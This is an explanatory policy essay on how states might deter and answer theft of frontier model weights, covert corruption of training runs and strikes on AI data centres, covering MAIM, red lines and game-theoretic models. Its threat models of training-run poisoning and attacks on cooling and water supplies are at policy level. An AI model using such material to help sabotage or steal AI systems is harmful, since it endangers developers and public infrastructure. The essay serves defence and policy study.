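# How states can deter and answer attacks on AI training compute and model weights

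## What can be attacked, and the basic ideas of deterrence

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Developers train them by running huge amounts of data through a cluster of specialised chips, while software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A rival state might steal the weights, spoil the training or wreck the machines. Deterrence is the effort to prevent such an attack by convincing the rival that it would not be worth it. If deterrence fails, the attacked government has to work out what happened, decide who did it and choose a response. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, identifies a significant gap in US policy in this area and recommends a national strategy for deterring theft, sabotage and coercion against US AI systems.

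### Training sites and model weights

Training compute means the chips, buildings, power and cooling that developers use to train AI models. Frontier developers concentrate these in very large sites. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, gathers estimates for eleven such sites in the United States and China. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. That is about three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

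An AI data centre cannot be hidden or moved, and its address is public. Damage to its power distribution or cooling can shut it down even if the servers are intact, as Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* points out. Its work is also hard to shift elsewhere, because the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling and older data centres cannot house them without rebuilding. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, which found that many critical components were on back order for years. Gladstone claimed that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. It redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the figure, though the long waits for parts make it more plausible.

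Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND showed that a thief avoids the high cost of training and pays only the much lower cost of running the model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to paying customers.

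The large size of model weights helps defenders somewhat. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and they are harder to smuggle out of a network than an idea, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes. A developer can also keep all the copies on a few guarded machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

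Customers reach AI models over the internet, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Some developers may also be renting data centre space beside their rivals. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that an American company in a shared data centre could be training its best model one rack away from a Chinese tenant.

RAND grades defences on five levels. The lowest uses off-the-shelf measures to stop amateurs, and the highest uses isolated networks meant to stop the most capable states. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level three. Its sources were two people familiar with the assessments, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes a developer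 at level three as able to withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by a technically advanced state.

### Three kinds of hostile act

Theft of weights means copying them without permission. The original stays where it was and works as before, so nothing is visibly missing.

Covert degradation means secretly interfering with a training run so that the finished model is worse than it should be. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that hackers or insiders could do this, and compare it with Stuxnet, the malware that covertly sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.

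A physical attack damages or destroys a site's chips, buildings, power or cooling. An intrusion into the cooling controls falls between a physical attack and a cyberattack, because it stops the machines as a strike would but leaves less evidence.

| Act | Visibility | Reversibility | Time to discovery | Can punishment undo anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Low: the original still works | None: nobody can recall a copy | Months or years, perhaps never | No. It can only hinder use of the copy or discourage the next theft |
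| Covert degradation | Low: looks like a disappointing run | Good, if a clean earlier version exists; the time is lost | Weeks or months, perhaps only when the developer tests the finished model | No, though it may stop an operation still under way |
| Physical attack | High | Partial: rebuilding takes months or longer | Minutes or hours | No, though it may stop further strikes |

Military planners know the bottom row best and find the top row, the theft of weights, the most awkward. Once weights are stolen, no response brings them back, and a thief who promises to delete the file may have kept another copy. The state can then only make the copy less useful, for instance by cutting off access to the chips the thief needs to run it at scale, or make the next theft look less attractive.

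Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives an estimate of six to twelve months for the usual gap between American and Chinese models. If that is right, time helps the defender a little, because a stolen model is worth most in its first months and loses value as others catch up. However, the thief can also use it as a starting point for further training.

Victims can recover better from covert degradation than from any other attack, if they notice it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can return to one that predates the interference. It is hard to know which copy to choose, because models also perform poorly for innocent reasons and the interference may be tiny compared with the whole run. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted samples needed to affect a model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

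Physical damage can also be partly permanent. After strikes on its Gulf data centres in March 2026, Amazon Web Services said that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. A developer can reduce the risk of losing weights this way by storing copies in several places, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. RAND advises holding weights on a limited number of closely watched systems.

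### What has happened so far

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all carried out overt, well-documented strikes on data centres in 2026, during wars already under way. The targets mainly served cloud and internet customers, although the Yandex facilities that Ukraine hit also held three supercomputers.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. As of February, Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced, persistent groups that states tend to run, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). RAND knows of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models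 from Meta and Mistral, and neither leak was a theft by a state.

Officials and data centre operators told Gladstone's researchers about two attacks on AI data centres. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's site. The other failed, but had it succeeded it would have put a similar site out of action for months. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither the company nor the attacker is named.

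Governments and companies do often report distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic alone attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Distillers query the model through accounts, as customers do, and the developer can close those accounts. Google calls distillation intellectual property theft, and headlines often shorten that to "model theft", but the distiller gets an imitation of the model, not its weights.

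The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened. IAPS, a think tank, found that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. State-sponsored Chinese groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Sabotage is even harder to detect from outside, because a skilfully sabotaged training run looks like an ordinary run that went badly.

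### An invented case

An invented case will serve as the running example. All its numbers are illustrative.

Country A is home to a leading AI developer and is at peace with its two main rivals, states B and C. While investigating why a training run keeps underperforming, the developer's engineers find that someone has been corrupting it for six weeks. They also find signs that a copy of the weights may have left the network. A's intelligence services produce a first attribution, meaning a judgement, with a stated confidence, of who carried out or ordered an attack. They give 60% to state B, 25% to state C and 15% to anyone else.

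The 15% is a real possibility because criminals do break into AI companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they broke into the infrastructure firm Fireworks in October 2026. An insider with a private grievance would also fall into that group. If A punished B based on this first estimate, there would be a 40% chance that B was innocent.

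A knows about the corruption but only suspects the theft, which would be worse because A cannot reverse it. A also does not know the length of the full attack cycle, the time from an attacker's first access to the finished effect, because the intruder must have been inside the network before the corruption began. A six-week loss can be serious. When Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks to strengthen its security, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

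### Denial, punishment and compellence

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the main ideas. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds and *G* what the attacker would gain. Let *q* be the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and *C* what the punishment would cost. Leaving aside the expense of the operation itself, an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

Suppose that, before the intrusion, B valued A's weights at 100 units and thought a theft had a 50% chance of success and a 20% chance of leading to a punishment that would do it 200 units of harm. Its expected gain was 50 units and its expected loss was 40, so it went ahead.

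Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or gain little. If A had moved its weights to isolated machines and cut B's chance of success to 30%, B would have expected to gain 30 and lose 40, and would not have attacked. Spare capacity works in the same way against physical attack. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that when a Russian strike destroyed a data centre of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost in September 2026, only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. A frontier training site is much harder to duplicate. Denial has the advantage for A of working against B, C and the criminals, without A having to know which of them is coming.

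Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to penalize the attacker afterwards. If better investigators in A had raised B's expected chance of punishment from 20% to 30%, B's expected loss would have risen from 40 to 60, more than the 50 it stood to gain. Punishment therefore depends on attribution in a way that denial does not.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several conditions for deterrence: clear red lines that the deterring state can monitor and has communicated, the ability and will to carry out the threat, a large enough threat, and an opponent who responds to costs and benefits as expected. A red line is an act that a state says, or lets others infer, will bring a serious response. The paper is about states that threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, but the same conditions apply to a state trying to deter sabotage. The monitoring condition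 is hardest to meet for theft and covert degradation.

Deterrence by punishment also needs assurance, a credible promise that an opponent who holds back will not be harmed. If B expects the same sanctions whether or not it attacks, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

Compellence is the use of threats or force to make an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. For example, A might tell B that sanctions will last until B's hackers leave the developer's network. Compellence usually demands more of the opponent than deterrence does, because the opponent has to change course with others watching and cannot claim, as a deterred state can, that it never meant to attack. It would be harder still if A demanded that B delete the stolen weights, because A could not check that B had done so.

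Limited force is military or destructive action that a state deliberately keeps small in target, scale and duration, to influence an opponent rather than defeat it. For example, state A might destroy only the server facility in state B that the intruders worked from.

An escalation ladder ranks possible actions from mild to severe, and governments use it both to plan their own moves and to interpret an opponent's. A state's ladder might run from a private protest through public accusation and sanctions to the destruction of a rival's server facility, with a wider military strike at the top. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of attacks on AI projects that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and ends in broader hostilities. It is part of their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

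Two governments may rank the severity of the same acts differently. State A might regard destroying an empty server building in State B as milder than imposing sanctions that cost State B billions, while State B regards any explosion on its soil as an act of war.

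## Why a state would attack a rival's AI programme

How A should respond to the intrusion depends on the attacker's motive, which also determines the gain *G* in the formula *p* × *G* > *q* × *C*. The attacker may want the capability for itself, fear that its rival is about to take a decisive lead, or already be at war and see a data centre as one more target. A threat large enough to deter a state that wants to steal the capability can fail to deter one that fears its rival's lead, or can frighten it further.

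### Gain, fear and wartime pressure

A state that attacks for gain wants a working copy of the model and time to use it. It therefore tends to hide the theft, leave the original intact and take anything else of commercial value. The distillation campaigns that US agencies attribute to Chinese firms fit this motive. Such an attacker can weigh theft against alternatives such as training its own model, so the defender can deter it by making theft harder or more expensive.

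A state that attacks out of fear wants to set back its rival's AI programme, whether or not it gains anything itself. It cares more about the rival's next model than the current one, so it is more likely to sabotage training or damage cooling, power or chip supplies. It may have protested or asked for talks beforehand. It may even want the victim to guess who did it, because the attack only works as a warning if the victim understands it.

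Wartime attacks can have a different motive. *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026) recounts how Iran struck three Amazon Web Services facilities after the United States and Israel attacked its military and senior leaders in February. Iran hit American bases and other civilian infrastructure in the same campaign, which suggests that it wanted to cause harm across the region and had no special interest in AI. Threats of punishment do little to deter a government that is already being bombed. Air defences and spare capacity limit the damage, but the attacks are likely to continue until the war ends.

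| Motive | Likely signs | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Quiet copying; the original still works; the rival's own models improve unexpectedly | Better security, and punishment that outweighs the value of the copy |
| Fear | Damage to unfinished models or the machines that train them; earlier protests or offers of talks | Assurance that the leader will not use its lead against the attacker, together with threats |
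| Wartime pressure | Open strikes, timed to the fighting, on data centres alongside bases or power stations | An end to the war; defences and spare capacity until then |

Fear is the motive with the weakest evidence, because nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training run. States can also have several motives at once, and these can change. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their development. If this is right, very good security could lead some states to go to war instead of stealing models.

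The running example shows why the motive matters. When B wanted A's weights for gain, raising its expected punishment from 40 units to 60 would have deterred it. Suppose instead that B fears A's next model. It sees a 20% chance that the model will give A a decisive lead and that A will use it against B, a loss B values at 5,000 units. Sabotage would cut that chance to 15%, which is worth 250 units to B. The same increase in expected punishment would no longer deter B, and neither would certain punishment, at 200 units.

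Now suppose A persuades B that the chance of disaster is only 2%. The same sabotage is then worth 25 units to B, so the original expected punishment of 40 deters it. A still needs the threat, because without it B would gain 25 units by attacking.

### When fear leads to a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause one. By AGI they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

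- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The risk of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the state that develops it first to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

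A has little control over how powerful B expects AI to become, but it can make sabotage less effective by spreading training across several sites, and it can make conflict look less inevitable through its own conduct. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres if AGI turns out to depend on very large training sites.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, as an earlier version did, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The most natural explanation seems to be that a state that already has AGI knows what it is worth and is in the stronger position, whereas a state that is behind has to guess how close its rival is and then attack a stronger opponent.

 
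B and C may fear an attack by A at least as much as they fear A's next model.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a similar problem in the case for racing. A government races to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it believes that the winner will have a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both beliefs are true, its rivals have strong reason to stop it by force. Clark also notes that advisers may make an attack more likely by convincing leaders of how powerful AI could become.

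### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this fear could be a source of stability. They assume that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival might either control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. They conclude that a great power will disable the project before either can happen.

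Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises to use its AI peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next.

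Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, which can target chip factories as well as training runs. If that is not enough, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Physical strikes on data centres come next, and the paper's view is that some leaders may contemplate them but that they are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

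Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the AI superpowers are already in a position of MAIM, because sabotage is relatively easy and MAIM needs no treaty to work. Hendrycks and Khoja support this by pointing out that today's AI data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the arrangement stable by making the escalation ladder clear to each other, building AI data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid false alarms. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Burdette and Demelash instead advise hardening and dispersing sites to make an attack less worthwhile. Which advice is better depends on how a rival interprets these measures.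 It may see a second training site as insurance but a bunker as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state following MAIM threatens to act before its rival finishes its project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur. They also describe the pursuit of total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. If B thinks this way, it will see corrupting A's training run as defensive and any punishment by A as a further attack.

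### Does MAIM describe the world?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the claim that states will sabotage each other from the claim that they should, and asks whether China shares the fear both claims depend on. The evidence is mixed. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A government that sees AI mainly as a way to improve its factories has much less reason to sabotage a rival's training run.

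A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the rationality of deterring ASI* objected that the paper presents its authors' preferred outcomes as inevitable, which could make the prediction self-fulfilling. The objection has some force, because a government that reads that sabotage is normal may start to prepare for it, and its rivals will notice the preparations.

Critics also object to MAIM as a policy, partly because the trigger is hard to see. Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can observe little of each other's AI projects and that capabilities may jump suddenly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. A red line that nobody can monitor fails one of the conditions for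 deterrence in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier triggers. Their first point is fair, but MAIM could still add to the danger, because a state that has prepared its sabotage in advance and regards it as legitimate can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that has not.

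Another problem is that the stakes encourage risk-taking. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses much the same thing by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. Since sabotage might fail, the state has reason to carry on. On that reasoning, the threat of sabotage deters nobody unless it includes harm beyond the project itself, and those larger threats are harder to believe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible and thinks it may speed up the race. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

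Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can help without stopping a project. A state can limit its threat to an especially dangerous method, such as a recursion, so that the rival can give up that method and keep the rest of its AI programme. A rival that persists reveals its intentions and has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. This is their strongest answer to Rehman and colleagues, because it leaves the rival better off complying than defying the threat. It works only if the threatening state can tell a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research, which brings back the problem of observation.

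### How much time an attack would buy

Another objection is that sabotage only delays a rival. In one quantitative model of physical strikes, the delay is roughly one to five years. The model uses a forecast of American and Chinese compute and assumes that more compute also speeds up software progress. It then removes a share of one country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches a given level of AI.

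In the model, attacks on data centres alone achieve little, even when they destroy 90% of a country's compute, because chip factories keep producing. For example, a country might have 100 units of compute and expect to have 300 a year later. If a strike destroys 90 units and the planned 200 still arrive, the country ends the year with 210. If production keeps growing as planned, it reaches 300 only about three months late.

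In the model, attacks on the small number of advanced chip and packaging plants cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. They work best early, before the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, but at that stage there is little evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify them. The effect lasts longer when factories and data centres are attacked together, and the longest delays come from destroying 90% of all new compute every month. No version of the model gives a delay of more than three years for an attack in the final year before superintelligence.

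These figures rest on strong assumptions. The model counts only damage to compute, and it assumes that the victim keeps racing and paying for new data centres. The real delay could be longer if the attack frightened investors. But it could be shorter if the government seized most of the surviving chips and gave them to its leading developer. In the model, this nearly cancels out a combined attack on data centres and factories. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

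Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. If the usual gap between American and Chinese models is six to twelve months, delaying the leader by a year could put the other country ahead, and a frightened state might think that well worth the risk. A state that wants to prevent superintelligence permanently would have to keep attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay it for some years while states build a verification system, and in principle that could be enough. But strikes on a country's soil are a poor way to begin negotiations about inspecting its data centres, and they would push it to move its work into secret, protected sites.

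### A game in which both sides sabotage

Game theory may also explain why two states might attack each other's AI projects when neither benefits. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better by cooperating. When the players choose only once, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

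The result comes from how each state ranks the four outcomes. From best to worst, they are sabotaging a rival that holds back, mutual restraint, mutual sabotage, and holding back while the rival sabotages. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this ranking, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A sabotages** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

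Suppose rival states A and B each choose whether to sabotage the other's AI programme. If B holds back, A gets 5 by sabotaging and 4 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by sabotaging whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

Suppose the threat of punishment cuts each state's payoff for sabotaging a restrained rival from 5 to 3. Each state now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, but still prefers sabotage if it expects sabotage. The threat therefore makes mutual restraint possible, and whether the states choose it depends on what each believes about the other, which is why assurance matters too.

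Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising because, in the standard theory, it can sustain restraint by making each player fear losing the other's cooperation later. With the numbers in the table, restraint can last if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, assuming that a single act of sabotage leads to mutual sabotage from then on. If one act of sabotage could bring a lead worth 20 instead of 5, each state would have to value the next round at least 89% as much as the present one, because future cooperation would have to outweigh a much larger immediate gain.

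The last version of Root's game adds dangers that the two countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, and these could create conditions for cooperation. But the game leaves out third parties. Besides B, A has to worry about C and criminals, and a deal with B would not bind them.

### The CNAS report and China's reaction

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official under President Obama. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would do at each stage.

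Stokes writes that a state that fell behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The final option is missiles and bombs, which he says would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk" (quoted in TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*).

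That headline goes further than Stokes does. He wants the US government to consider whether strikes on Chinese data centres would be feasible, including before China has AGI, and to weigh the risk of a general war. CNAS's formal recommendations include an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and diplomatic channels with China. CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, so gaining a rival's technology is a motive for Americans too.

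Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. The longer this process takes, the less reason a rival has to attack just before AGI is built. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres for what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

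Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that both countries are nuclear powers and called for international cooperation on AI. It also emphasised the think tank's links with past administrations and suggested that its ideas could become official policy. An editorial shows the public line, not what China's leaders privately believe. Even so, it suggests that a rival may read a think tank's options as a government's intentions, and may weigh A's assurances against everything else that people in A publish.

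### Reading the motive in the invented case

A's evidence suggests two motives. Corrupting a training run for six weeks gives the attacker nothing to use, which suggests that it feared A's programme. The signs that someone copied the weights suggest that whoever took them wanted to use the model. One attacker could have had both motives, stealing the current model to catch up and corrupting the next one to gain time. But B may have taken the weights while C corrupted the run, in which case punishing only B would not address the sabotage.

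If A mistakes a frightened B for a thief, it will impose sanctions and probably continue its programme in greater secrecy, which is what B feared. A would see its mistake if B's attacks shifted from networks to power, cooling or chip supplies, or if B made military preparations with no other obvious purpose. If A mistakes a greedy B for a frightened one, it may offer talks and more openness while B goes on stealing. A would see this mistake if the intrusions continued at the same rate during the talks and targeted material, such as customer records, that has no bearing on B's security.

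A can act without being sure of B's motive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Such resilience helps against all three motives, and A's restraint can itself reassure B. But some protective measures alarm a rival more than others. Isolating the weights from outside networks makes theft harder and leaves the training site visible to B. Burying the whole site in a mountain would protect it better, but B could see the digging and might attack before A finished.

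## Setting red lines before an attack

A could have tried to influence B long before the intrusion by making clear which acts would bring a serious response. Suppose a year earlier A's government had set out to write a red line to protect its AI industry. It would have had to decide which acts the line covered, how precisely to word it, whether to announce it or pass it on privately, and what response to promise.

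### Four choices

A broad line, such as "no hostile acts against our AI companies", covers things intelligence services do all the time, such as reading a company's email. A would not punish all of them, and B would soon notice. A narrow line is easier to enforce but leaves gaps. If A forbids only the theft of weights, B can corrupt a training run for six weeks without crossing the line.

Red lines are hard to word exactly because the technology keeps changing. A red line that protects "frontier models" needs a definition of "frontier," such as a list of companies or a minimum amount of training compute, and either could be out of date within a year.

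A public red line reaches B, C and everyone else at once, and it puts A's reputation at stake because voters and allies will see if A does nothing. A private message can be more exact, and B's leaders can comply without seeming to give in. But B knows that A can drop a private threat without embarrassment, and a message to B does not deter C.

If A names the punishment, B can work out whether the attack is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, when B feared A's next model, it valued sabotage at 250 units, so even a certain 200-unit punishment would not have deterred it. If A threatens only "serious consequences", B has to guess and may underestimate the punishment.

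### Seven conditions and two possible lines

A could test a draft against the checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. It gives seven conditions for successful deterrence, here slightly reworded:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
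2. The state that draws the line can monitor it.
3. That state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits, though not necessarily with perfect rationality.

MIRI used the list to assess MAIM and found that red lines were MAIM's main weakness. The table applies the list to two red lines that A might draw to protect its own industry.

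| Condition | "No theft of frontier weights" | "No physical attack on a training site" |
|---|---|---|
| No way round the line | Partly met: B can distil the model or steal training methods instead | Partly met: B can cut off the site's power or water instead |
| Monitoring | Fails: the original still works, so A may never know | Mostly met: a missile is obvious, but a fire may look like an accident |
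| Clear communication | Partly met: "frontier" needs a definition | Met: the sites are easy to identify |
| Ability to respond | Met for sanctions, though A cannot get the copy back | Met |
| Willingness to respond | Doubtful: A probably spies on B too | Stronger, but doubtful if B has nuclear weapons |
| Harm outweighs gain | Fails while A catches few thieves | Met if B wants gain, but may fail if B fears A's lead or is at war |
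| Response to costs and benefits | Usually met | Usually met in peacetime |

The line against theft fails mainly because A cannot monitor it, which also weakens the threat. With the 20% chance of punishment from the earlier example, A would have to threaten a penalty of more than 250 units to outweigh B's expected gain of 50, and B might not believe A would impose such a heavy penalty for espionage. The threat would be even less believable from a government that followed CNAS's advice to prepare to steal a rival's AGI technology.

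The line against physical attack is much easier to monitor, but it protects only the site itself. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of American AI infrastructure by the think tank American Security Project, notes that most water systems serving the main data centre clusters belong to small public utilities with few IT staff. In November 2023 Iranian hackers broke into the controls of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced it to switch to manual operation. A similar attack on a utility that supplies a training site's cooling water could stop the machines without anyone touching the site.

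The physical line also fails to deter the attackers most likely to cross it, a frightened state or one already at war. MIRI notes that leaders who think their country's survival is at stake may accept risks they would normally refuse, although a cautious government might still hold back if it thought failure very likely.

MIRI proposes fixing MAIM by drawing the line earlier, around things that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A could adapt this idea by forbidding unauthorised entry into the networks that hold the weights, where its developers have their own sensors. That would catch an attacker sooner, but it would also cover much ordinary spying. Or A could forbid the use of a stolen model, which it might detect if a rival's product behaved too much like the original. This would make the copy less valuable to a thief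 that wanted to sell access to it, though it would not prevent the theft.

A could extend the red line for training sites to the power, water and cooling they depend on. That would make the line broader and vaguer, since a power station may also serve a city, and B may have other reasons to attack it.

### A sharp line or a blurred one

The best argument for a precise line is that a rival is more likely to believe it, because everyone will notice if A fails to punish what it said it would. Precision also prevents mistakes. B's leaders may not realise that A would treat the corruption of a training run as seriously as an explosion, and B's hackers need to know where to stop. A vague threat of "serious consequences" can sound like routine diplomatic language.

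The main argument for ambiguity is that a rival that knows exactly where the line is also knows what it can do safely. If the line is vague, the rival has to worry about everything near it. Ambiguity also lets A's leaders consider the circumstances, such as how sure they are of the culprit and what else is happening between the two countries. MIRI's example is American policy on Taiwan. The United States does not say whether it would fight, but China understands that a large-scale attack could bring military intervention and severe economic damage.

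An example shows how the choice affects an attacker. Suppose B is deciding how far to go inside the developer's network, and each step includes the ones before it. B would lose 200 units if punished, and A can trace 30% of intrusions to their source. Under the sharp line, A has promised to punish weight theft but no lesser intrusion, and B believes it. Under the blurred line, A has only warned against "serious intrusions". If B is cautious, it thinks this may cover a lot. If B is sceptical, it thinks A is probably bluffing. Each cell gives B's expected result in units, with the chance of punishment in brackets.

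| How far B goes | Expected gain | Sharp line | Blurred line, cautious B | Blurred line, sceptical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps the network | 10 | **+10** (0%) | **+8** (1%) | +10 (0%) |
| Copies staff email | 20 | +20 (0%) | +4 (8%) | +18 (1%) |
| Copies training methods | 30 | **+30** (0%) | −6 (18%) | +24 (3%) |
| Copies the weights | 50 | −10 (30%) | −4 (27%) | **+38** (6%) |

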